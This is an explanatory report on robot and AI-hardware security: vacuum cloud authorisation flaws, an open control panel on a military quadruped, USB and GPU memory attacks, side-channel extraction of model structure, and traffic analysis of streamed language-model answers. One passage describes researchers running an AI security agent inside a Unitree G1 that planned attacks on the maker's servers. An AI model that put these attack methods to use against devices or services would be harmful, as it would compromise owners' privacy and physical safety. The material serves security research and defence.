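A robot may also send data to outside parties without an attack. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded what a G1 robot sent to two outside servers, reading the data inside the robot before it was encrypted. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, so the ten-minute recording covers only two or three reports. The researchers found no notice to the user and no request for consent.

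| Strength of the evidence | Data |
|---|---|
| Recorded in the reports | Battery condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, which services were running, processor and memory use |
| Seen moving inside the robot or on its local network | Microphone audio, camera video and LiDAR point clouds |
| Suggested by the researchers, not confirmed | Sending that audio, video and mapping data to outside servers |

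Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in the body of their brief that their limited inspection couldn't confirm the last row. They found software for streaming video to a cloud service, which shows that the robot could send video but doesn't show that it did. The abstract of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. The recorded reports don't support that claim. They contain sensor data such as joint readings and orientation, which show when the robot is in use and how it is moving but reveal far less than a recording of a meeting would.

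The brief's own figures leave a puzzle. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages

4,600 × 8 / 300 ≈ 123 bits per second

Yet the researchers also give data rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the two connections. The higher rate is more than 8,000 times the rate needed to send the reports. If the robot sustained that rate for the whole session, most of the traffic was data the researchers did not decode, but if it was a short peak, the robot may have sent little besides the reports. The brief doesn't specify which, and a longer recording of everything the robot sends would settle the question.

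The researchers argue that the reports breach European data-protection law, but this is their legal opinion, not a regulator's ruling. In its 29 September statement, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum, Unitree promised to fix "network-related issues" but did not mention telemetry.

The unencrypted audio and video on the local network are a more immediate concern, because anyone else on that network could record them without breaking into the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still describe the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. They also credit it with having no built-in secrets, which seems to contradict their finding that the whole fleet shares one key for Bluetooth and another for configuration files.

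They also ran an AI security agent on the G1 to see what an intruder could do from inside it. The agent listed the robot's connections and planned attacks on Unitree's servers. It did not carry them out because the servers refused anonymous logins and the researchers chose not to log in with the robot's own certificates. Alias Robotics develops this agent, and the brief recommends similar agents as a defence.

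### Shark vacuums and the missing second question

Vacuum cleaners made by the US company SharkNinja had a stronger form of identity than the robots in the UniPwn case. Each one proved who it was to a cloud service, hosted by Amazon Web Services, with a certificate backed by a secret key. The service still had to decide what each machine was allowed to do. A sound rule has two conditions:

allow a request = the sender's identity is genuine AND the sender has rights over the device concerned

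Security engineers call the first condition authentication and the second authorisation. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), the penetration tester Edwin Shuttleworth explains that SharkNinja's service enforced only authentication. Anyone with a certificate from any vacuum could read other vacuums' messages and send them commands. Software on the vacuums ran the text in one part of the messages they received as a root command.

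An independent researcher known as tokay0 discovered this flaw by extracting a certificate from a Shark vacuum he owned. Extracting it required physical access and weaknesses in the vacuum's own protections, but everything after that worked over the internet. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he used the certificate to control a second Shark vacuum he owned and watch live video from its camera. The flaw also exposed stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

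He then watched the traffic in one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of the machines (44 per cent) gave a response associated with the command feature. He observed these machines but did not control them. The number at risk could be lower, if some of them would have rejected a command, or higher, since a certificate worked only within its own region and he watched just one. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

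He reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja repaired it on 20 July, about a week after he published. Owners did not need to install anything because the flaw was in the cloud service's rules.

The same mistake had surfaced earlier in the year at DJI, a maker of drones and vacuums. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* describes how Sammy Azdoufal built an app to drive his new vacuum with a games controller and discovered by accident that DJI's servers accepted his login for about 7,000 machines in 24 countries. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks.

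### The Vision 60 and its open control panel

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published in July, reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control panel without logging in. From there they could watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage sensors including the LiDAR and satellite positioning, and trigger the emergency stop.

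INCIBE lists two further flaws in the same version of the control app. An attacker with a modified copy of the app could join the operator's session, watch the video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing. The robot and the app also did not verify each other's messages, so someone on the local network could intercept them, disconnect the operator and keep the operator from regaining control.

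All of this requires access to the Wi-Fi. An INCIBE advisory of October 2025 suggests that this may not have been hard to get, because researchers found the robot's Wi-Fi credentials in an earlier version of the app, which encrypted them but failed to keep them secret. In that version, an attacker could also imitate the operator's tablet by recording its messages and sending similar ones from another device. The robot can connect through the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, so INCIBE rated this flaw as open to remote attackers, not only to those nearby or on the same network.

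When INCIBE published its advisories, it reported no solution to either set of flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) found the later advisory unchanged on 4 December 2026.

### The faults that recur

| Case | Where the attack starts | Central mistake | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Bluetooth range | One key for the fleet, unchecked Wi-Fi fields | Unitree said in September 2025 that most fixes were complete |
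| Go2 middleware | The robot's network | No check on who sends a program | Likely to stay open in EDU versions |
| Go2 phone app | Data on a controlling phone | Service runs altered actions as root | Fixed in firmware V1.1.13, February 2026 |
| UniBLEed | Bluetooth range and a free account | No ownership check, then a memory error | Cloud fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 of 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it |
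| Shark | One vacuum's certificate, then the internet | Certificate valid for other machines | Fixed in the cloud, July 2026 |
| Vision 60 | The robot's Wi-Fi | No login | No solution reported |

Attacking robots is more worthwhile when they share a secret. Few people would spend 100 hours extracting a key that opens one robot, but if 10,000 robots share the key, the same work comes to 36 seconds per robot. The Shark certificates belonged to individual machines, but the cloud's rules let any one of them be used to reach other machines, as a shared key would.

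Engineers have long trusted the local network. An engineer who assumes that only the owner can join a robot's Wi-Fi has little reason to add a login. But visitors, neighbours with the password and infected devices can be on the same network, and UniBLEed shows that attackers can also connect the robot to a network they control. The G1 also runs its own Wi-Fi access point.

Provisioning creates a security risk when the set-up channel stays open afterwards. A robot needs to accept an unfamiliar phone only once, when its owner first sets it up. The UniPwn and UniBLEed attacks worked on Unitree robots already in service because the robots still accepted set-up messages from anyone nearby. A US government advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database also warns that attackers within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could take complete control of some vacuums and lawnmowers from ECOVACS,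 another Chinese maker.

Missing ownership checks do the most damage per mistake, because a cloud service connects the whole fleet. The Chaos Computer Club talk on Unitree describes a different cloud flaw that let its speakers remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet. Cloud flaws are also easier to fix across a fleet. Unitree and SharkNinja each closed a hole for every customer by changing their own servers, whereas a firmware fix protects only the robots that install it. Only the Vision 60 flaws, which are in the robot and its app, still have no reported fix.

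### What root access adds to sensor deception

An attacker with a laser or a loudspeaker can shift a sensor reading only as far as physics allows. In the notation of the control loop, where the true state xₖ produces a reading yₖ and the controller answers with a command uₖ, a physical attack adds a disturbance aₖ:

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ) + aₖ

An attacker with root access can instead replace the reading yₖ with any value in every frame, even from another country. They can also leave the readings alone and replace the command uₖ, so the motors receive a command the controller never issued.

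Root access undermines sensor fusion, which protects a robot only while an attacker cannot falsify the data from all its sensors at once. To make a delivery robot ignore a pedestrian, an attacker with root access can delete the person from the camera image and the LiDAR data at the same moment, so that both show an empty pavement. They can also send the operator an old recording in which nothing is wrong.

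Laflamme says an attacker could also replace the G1's onboard AI models with altered ones, tamper with its perception and movement, and disable its collision detection. He puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child. Control of the computer that runs the robot's movement would make these attacks possible. The published accounts of his tests describe him gaining that control, but not using it to make a G1 walk into something.

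Root access has limits too. An attacker can make a humanoid fall over by feeding it false data, but needs a good understanding of its software to make it walk somewhere useful. Some robots also have separate motor controllers with their own limits, which the main computer may be unable to change. However, an attacker may not need root access. The Vision 60's open panel offered steering and live video through controls that Ghost Robotics had built for the operator.

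Safety checks that run on the compromised computer, such as a program that compares each plan with a speed limit or the customer's order, offer little protection because the attacker can edit them. A stop button in the app may fail for the same reason, or because the attacker has cut off the operator's connection. A physical switch that disconnects the motors from the battery would still work if someone is close enough to press it.

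## What can someone do who can touch the hardware or plug something into it?

Someone who buys, finds or steals a delivery robot can take it home, open the case and work on it for weeks, and the maker may never find out. Few people outside the operator's staff can reach a server in a locked data centre, but makers sell edge devices to strangers, and owners leave them on pavements and in hotel corridors.

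*A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) ranks physical access as the most powerful of four kinds of access to an AI system. They note that the maker of an edge device often can't trust the device's owner. An owner has little reason to sabotage their own robot, but the model inside may be valuable to a competitor, and the keys may open other machines. For example, the Shark certificate that worked on other people's vacuums came from a vacuum the researcher had bought.

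### Debug ports and stored files

Engineers use debug ports on a circuit board to load software and inspect memory during manufacture. If a port still works after the device is sold, an attacker can do the same, as the Go2 audit showed. Banerjee and colleagues also list cold-boot attacks, in which an attacker cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. If the maker stored the model unencrypted, an attacker can copy it like any other file.

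A maker can disable the port before sale, but that makes faults in returned devices harder to diagnose. Locking the port with a key keeps repairs possible, but each device needs its own key, because a shared key would expose the whole fleet, as it did with UniPwn. An attacker can also bypass the port and read the storage chip directly, so the maker has to encrypt the stored model and keep the key inside the processor. The model then takes slightly longer to load, and nobody can recover the data if the processor fails. Secure boot, which lets a device start only software signed by its maker, stops altered firmware from running but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model.

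### USB devices that claim to be keyboards

When someone plugs in a USB device, it sends the computer a description of its functions, such as camera, disk or keyboard. The computer loads matching drivers without checking that the description is accurate. One device may have several functions, so a malicious memory stick can also identify itself as a keyboard and send keystrokes, which the computer accepts as if they came from the user. Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated this attack, called BadUSB, in 2014 by rewriting the firmware of ordinary USB devices. Antivirus software often misses it because the malicious code is in the device's own controller.

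In August 2025, Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov of the security company Eclypsium presented BadCam, which does the same with two models of Lenovo webcam. Each webcam runs Linux, which can let a device present itself as other kinds of USB device. The webcams also accepted new firmware without checking for the maker's digital signature, so an attacker could replace the firmware and make the webcam also act as a keyboard while the camera continued to work normally.

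An attacker could send someone an altered webcam, or break into a computer remotely and reprogram the webcam already attached to it. In the second case, the webcam could reinfect the computer even after the owner wiped it and reinstalled everything. Michael and Shkatov believe they were the first to show that an attacker can make a harmless USB device malicious while it stays plugged in.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), the official record of the flaw, describes an attacker with physical access and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10. In August 2025, it listed no known exploitation. The rating does not cover remote attacks, which could start with a Linux flaw that SecurityWeek identifies and that attackers had already used to take over computers. But a remote attacker must control the computer before reaching the webcam, so the webcam flaw mainly helps an intruder keep access. Lenovo fixed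 it in firmware version 4.8.0. Eclypsium suspects that other USB devices running Linux have the same weakness, but it tested only these two models.

A device posing as a keyboard is less useful to an attacker on a robot that shows a login prompt than on an office computer with someone logged in. But a device with rewritten firmware can also identify itself as a network adapter, which might be enough to let the attacker send commands to a robot whose middleware accepts messages from anyone on the local network.

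An allow-list specifies which USB devices a computer will accept. A list of approved product numbers is weak protection, because each device reports its own number and a rewritten webcam still reports the genuine one. Listing the functions allowed at each port is safer. If a robot's camera port accepts only video, the computer ignores the false keyboard, although the webcam could still send false images. The main drawback is upkeep, since a strict list may reject a spare part or a technician's keyboard until someone updates it.

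### Devices that read memory directly

Graphics cards, network cards and many AI accelerators use direct memory access (DMA) for faster transfers. DMA lets them read and write the host's memory without the processor handling each transfer. Some external ports, such as Thunderbolt, offer the same access, whereas an ordinary USB device can't choose where its data go in the computer's memory. Without restrictions, a malicious device with DMA could copy encryption keys from memory or overwrite part of the operating system.

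An IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts each device's access to memory. The operating system gives it a table of the memory pages that each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other page. Checking requests and updating the table take time, so some systems run with the IOMMU turned off.

The IOMMU limits which memory a device can write to, but doesn't check the data it writes. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) exploited this after taking control of an NVIDIA GPU. They made the GPU write false values into memory that it was allowed to use for communicating with its driver. The driver trusted these values, which caused it to write to operating system memory that the GPU itself couldn't reach. This gave the researchers root access with the IOMMU turned on. A stricter IOMMU table would not have helped, because the GPU needs the memory it shares with the driver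 to work. The driver would have to check data from the GPU as carefully as data from any untrusted source.

### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

Encrypting a model's file doesn't hide what the chip does when it runs the model. A chip's power use and electromagnetic field change as its circuits switch, and a recording of these changes is called a trace. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) dates this kind of side-channel attack to the 1990s, when researchers used it to recover secrets from smart cards.

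A neural network's layers leave different patterns in a trace because they do different amounts and kinds of work. For a standard convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image,

multiplications = output height × output width × number of filters × filter height × filter width × input channels

A layer with a 28 × 28 output, 3 × 3 filters and one input channel needs 56,448 multiplications if it has 8 filters and 225,792 if it has 32. The number of filters determines how much data the next layer receives, so it affects that layer's pattern too.

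In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used such patterns to recover the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs small models in cameras and other devices. They recorded the electromagnetic trace of an unknown model, ran every plausible first layer on the same hardware and chose the one whose trace matched best. They then held that layer fixed and repeated the process for the next one.

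Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 possible settings for a layer. For a three-layer network, testing one layer at a time takes at most 3 × 5,528 = 16,584 trials, compared with 5,528³, or about 170 billion, for testing every combination.

The method recovered layer types, sizes and other settings with 99.91 per cent accuracy on widely used image-recognition models, including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. It did not recover the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does with an image. Networks with branches were harder, because the trace showed that two branches joined but not always where each began.

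The attacker needs physical possession of the device while it runs the model, and has to remove the cooling parts to place a probe close to the chip. They must also know which software runs the model, and be able to feed the model inputs and load test models onto the hardware. They don't need to see the model's answers or know the chip's internal design. An owner or a thief could meet these conditions, but a passer-by could not. Shipman, writing for North Carolina State University, says the researchers reported the weakness to Google.

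*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of attack to accelerators built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. The attack aims to recover the accelerator's hardware configuration.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with TPUXtract, proposes a defence for the Edge TPU. The method is to train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and choose among them at random each time the model runs. An attacker who averages many traces therefore mixes the versions together. The defence protects only the weights and assumes the attacker already knows the layer types and sizes, so it doesn't counter TPUXtract itself. It is still useful because other researchers have recovered weights from edge chips, including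 NVIDIA's Jetson.

To measure the leak, the researchers compared traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs:

t = (mean of fixed traces − mean of random traces) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

σ² is the variance of each set and N is the number of traces in it. By convention, a t above 4.5 indicates a detectable leak. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, two versions per layer reduced the peak t from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the input causes much of the leak. With eight versions made as different as possible, most of the second layer's readings fell below 4.5, but the peak stayed slightly above it.

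That last test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, the smaller sample alone would lower t by a factor of about 2.2. An attacker who records more traces could therefore find a leak that this test missed.

The defence also slows the model. Protecting just two layers of EfficientNet, a larger image model, raised the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. That cuts the maximum rate from about 51 images a second to 16, too slow for a camera that records 30 images a second. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

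#### What a stolen model is good for

An attacker with a copy of a robot's perception model can develop a deceptive image at home, running millions of trials on a computer. Without a copy, as Smith and Ingram note, the attacker has to infer the model's behaviour by querying the real system. Repeated trials on a robot in the street are slow and may attract attention.

In the sticker tests on commercial cars, the researchers had only public models. With a stolen copy, they could have designed the stickers for the cars' own software. The layer sizes from TPUXtract are less useful than a full copy, but they let an attacker build a substitute with the same structure and train it to behave like the original. Even with a perfect copy, an attacker would still have to deal with distance, lighting and other sensors.

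### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU as the victim can also exploit the physics of its memory chips without touching them. Customers of some cloud services can do this because they share a card.

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, and enough leakage turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on an NVIDIA GPU.

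They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number:

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + fraction)

The exponent e has five bits, and the highest is worth 16. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the rest of the calculation. One such flip cut one model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and all five models tested fell below 1 per cent.

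NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits. ECC repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, so it would have stopped the attack. On this card, the RTX A6000, it can slow a model by up to 10 per cent and uses 6.25 per cent of the memory.

In *GPUBreach*, the same laboratory used bit flips to take over the card. A GPU's memory holds page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The researchers flipped a bit in their own program's table so that it pointed to another page table, which they could then rewrite to reach all of the card's memory. This let them steal encryption keys and a language model's weights, and they then took over the host through the GPU's driver. ECC was off, as it was by default at two cloud providers they checked. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

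*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by reading the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection.

| Attack | NVIDIA card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
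| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The increase matters because ECC fails when two flips land in the same 16-byte block. If N flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is

N(N − 1) / 2W

Each section of the A6000's memory has about 8.4 million blocks. GPUHammer's two flips per section would share a block about once in 8.4 million cases. GPUThor's 14,311 flips per section should produce about 12 pairs that share a block, and the researchers found an average of 13.

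With ECC on, two flips in a block stop every program on the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused this about once an hour on the A6000. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, as it does on some cloud systems, the card is out of service for

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23 per cent of the time

After nine such errors in one section of memory, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective and became eligible for replacement.

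Lin and colleagues also gained root access to the host computer with ECC on. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, long enough for an attack they had prepared. They found 94 double flips, 26 of them suitable for this attack, which worked only with the IOMMU off. They also found one triple flip, which the ECC wrongly corrected as a single error without stopping the card. An attack using that flip worked even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes.

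The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports takeovers on all four cards with error correction (ECC) on. The paper shows this only for the A6000, because the cloud provider of the other three didn't let the researchers turn ECC on. The researchers found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on cards with other types of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory common in AI data centres.

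In a notice of August 2026, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and an IOMMU together. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That fits the results, since an IOMMU would have left the researchers with one usable error instead of 27. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Stronger error correction would use more memory and bandwidth, and giving each customer a separate card would cost more.

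### Devices on the memory bus

A robot maker that runs its model on a rented server may not want the server's owner to see the model or the customers' images. Confidential computing is meant to protect data and computation on machines that the customer doesn't control, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. The processor encrypts the protected program's data in memory. It also uses a secret key to sign a statement of which hardware and software it is running, which is called attestation.

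The TEE.fail researchers defeated this protection in 2025 with a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000 and that the device can record everything passing between the two. The data were encrypted, but SC Media traces the attack to the deterministic encryption that Intel and AMD use. In simplified form,

ciphertext = E(key, memory address, data)

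The same data written to the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a program writes a secret to one address one bit at a time, only two ciphertexts ever appear there. An attacker who sees the sequence of ciphertexts learns the secret, except for which ciphertext stands for 0 and which for 1.

The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. A dishonest operator with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that a server is protected. The researchers also used the keys to undermine the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs, so that an AI program could run with no protection. According to SecurityWeek, the attack requires physical access to the server, which limits it mainly to the operator's staff and people who handle the machine before it is installed.

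AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what the technology is designed to stop. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. Customers therefore have to trust the operator's staff and physical security as well as the processor, although a large part of the reason to pay for confidential computing is to avoid having to trust the operator.

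Encrypted memory still prevents someone from reading a model directly out of the memory chips. The processor could also hide repeated values by mixing into the encryption a counter that changes with every write. It would have to store the counters and protect them from tampering, which takes memory and slows each access. Soldering the memory to the circuit board makes it harder to insert a device, but also makes faulty memory harder to replace. These measures may be easier to justify in a robot than in a guarded data centre, because the robot's maker can't control who opens the case.

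## What can an attacker learn or change on the link between a device and a remote model?

An attacker who can't open the delivery robot or the server may still be able to watch the traffic between them. Robots, phones and home devices normally protect this traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that web browsers use. TLS hides the words and images in a message but not its timing, its direction or its length. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*, the common forms of TLS encryption preserve length almost exactly:

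size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

The length matters more for language models than for most web pages because most services stream the model's answers. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the service sends each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. If a server sent a 300-token answer in one piece, an eavesdropper would learn its total length and how long it took. Streaming can reveal 300 separate lengths and the 299 time gaps between tokens.

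In an example from *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into pieces of five and seven letters, so an eavesdropper who subtracts the constant learns those two lengths. Many pairs of word fragments have the same lengths, but far fewer sentences fit a sequence of several hundred lengths. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the sentences from the lengths.

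The gaps also carry information. To save time, some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* summarises a test in which an eavesdropper used these patterns to pick a user's question from a list of 50. Accuracy was between 77.6 and 100 per cent for four decoding schemes when the answers varied little. When they varied more, it fell to 24 per cent for one scheme, still well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

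### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could tell what a conversation was about without recovering any of its text. The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to a model 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, then tested them on versions of the money-laundering question left out of training.

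They repeated this for 28 models from the main providers. Their score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of sensitive conversations that raise an alarm). A perfect classifier gets 100 per cent. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9 and 84.0 per cent, and one of Amazon's Nova models had the lowest score, 71.2 per cent.

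### How many alarms would be right?

In the experiment, nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network, almost none are, and even a very accurate classifier can then raise mostly false alarms. If b is the share of conversations on the sensitive topic, r the recall and f the share of ordinary conversations that raise a false alarm,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

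Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is sensitive, recall is 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 0.01 per cent. A million conversations then include 100 sensitive ones, of which the eavesdropper catches 50. The other 999,900 produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in three is correct.

McDonald and Bar Or project much better results. At the same ratio of 10,000 to 1, they project 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall for 17 models, and for eight of those, precision is still 100 per cent at 50 per cent recall. But the projections depend on very few errors. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision drops from 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. By the formula, 10.5 per cent corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 ordinary questions. The researchers had only 11,716 such questions, so the drop reflects at most about five false alarms.

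A test of this size can't establish a precision of 100 per cent either. If a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or 0.026 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate and 50 per cent recall, only 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

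The attack can still do harm. A government may not care if two out of three alarms flag the wrong person, and one that watches the same people for weeks can wait for repeated alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also found that their classifiers improved with more training data.

### Later tests

Padding by a large provider may not protect people who use its model through another company's app. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. A smaller company that builds a chatbot on a vendor's model receives the answer on its own server, then usually streams it to the user token by token without padding.

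The researchers used network traffic to assign medical conversations to one of ten topics. They were right 73.0 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o programming interface, which groups tokens, and 92.0 per cent with a chatbot built on a GPT model. They also reconstructed whole conversations, and report recovering about 70 per cent of the information on average. But their attacker had an advantage because the prompts followed a fixed structure and the attacker could collect thousands of examples from the same app.

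In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a larger set of recordings in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They put 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, which gave 60,000 conversations. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the kind of request, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7 per cent accuracy. Guessing among the six kinds of request would be right 16.7 per cent of the time.

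They also recorded teams of AI agents working together, and identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5 to 78 per cent, depending on how the team was organised. Of these tests, this is the closest to a robot fleet, where an observer might want to know whether a robot is delivering a parcel or asking for help. An attacker who knew which model was in use could also design a deceptive sign for it.

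These accuracies are weak evidence of how well surveillance would work on a real network. The classifier always chose from a short list that contained the right answer, so the tests did not include the 10,000-to-1 problem. Pouryousef and colleagues also ran the models on their own server, without the padding that some commercial providers now use.

### Padding, batching and their costs

OpenAI responded to Whisper Leak by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service copied the method. Mistral made a similar change, and Microsoft reports that xAI also deployed a protection. Other providers already sent several tokens at a time, probably for reasons unrelated to security. McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked less well than on most others:

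| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more data, and timing still leaks |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The first row comes from Azure's actual padding, while the researchers simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic from OpenAI.

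Padding lowers the attack's score by only four or five points, yet Microsoft considers the padded service no longer at practical risk. The small drop matters because the attacker is looking for a rare topic. A slightly higher rate of false alarms barely changes the score but can produce far more false matches than true ones. Before padding, the attack scored 98.6 per cent against GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers, with a projected precision of 100 per cent at 50 per cent recall. Against the same model on Microsoft's servers, it scored 93.4 per cent, but its projected precision was only 2.3 per cent at 10 per cent recall. Because small changes in the score can have such large effects, a modest improvement in the attack could undo the defence.

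Larger batches helped most models more than they helped GPT-4o mini, but batch size doesn't reliably predict how well a model resists the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent almost 18 tokens at a time, and the attack on it still had a projected precision of 100 per cent at 5 per cent recall. The strongest defence is to send messages of equal size at a constant rate, so that the traffic looks the same whatever the model writes. This delays long answers and wastes data when the model is producing little text, which would be expensive for a robot on a mobile connection.

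A robot has an easier option than a chatbot because nobody is reading its plan as it appears. The server can wait until the plan is complete, then send it in one message padded to a standard length. If the robot needs the whole plan before it moves, this adds almost no delay. A robot that talks to people would be delayed more, because it could not start speaking until the model had finished.

### Connections that skip the certificate check

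To change a message, an attacker has to be at one end of the encrypted connection. TLS prevents this with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular server. The device should check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the name on it is the server's. If the device skips either check, an attacker on the path can present their own certificate. The device then sets up an encrypted connection to the attacker, who opens a second encrypted connection to the real server and can read and alter every message they relay.

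Many home devices accept a replaced server certificate, which lets an attacker on the link decrypt their traffic. In *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025), Jin, Song and colleagues replaced the certificates that 40 devices received when they reconnected to their servers. Twenty-three devices accepted the replacements, in connections to 38 of the 106 servers involved. The decrypted traffic included device logs and a field that appeared to hold a device's secret key. An earlier American study found the same fault in 11 of 32 devices, but the two studies tested different products several years apart, so they don't show that the problem is growing.

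The phone apps that control such devices can be just as insecure. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to operate 37,349 Android apps while intercepting their connections, and found that 8,374 (22.4 per cent) accepted a bad certificate. Half of these apps had been vulnerable for more than 1,300 days. About 41 per cent of the faults came from third-party code libraries.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-66406 Detail*, two cleaning robots, the DEEBOT PRO M1 and K1VAC, make some connections with the certificate check turned off. An attacker who alters the data sent to the robot over these connections may be able to run code with administrator rights and take control of the whole machine. If a robot relies on a remote model, an attacker could also do harm without running any code, for example by changing "wait" to "cross" in the model's answer.

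The attacker must first get onto the path, for instance by running the Wi-Fi network that the device joins. The remedy is to turn on certificate checks, but this also exposes the maker's mistakes. If a certificate expires or the device's clock is wrong, a device that enforces the checks refuses to connect, and thousands of robots could lose access to their model at once. That may be why some developers turn the checks off during testing and never turn them back on.

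### Relays that can rewrite an answer

Some customers choose to send their requests through a relay, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, often at a lower price or for customers in countries where the original service isn't available. The relay has to decrypt each request to forward it, so it can read and change both the question and the answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a customer can switch to a relay by changing only the address their program sends requests to.

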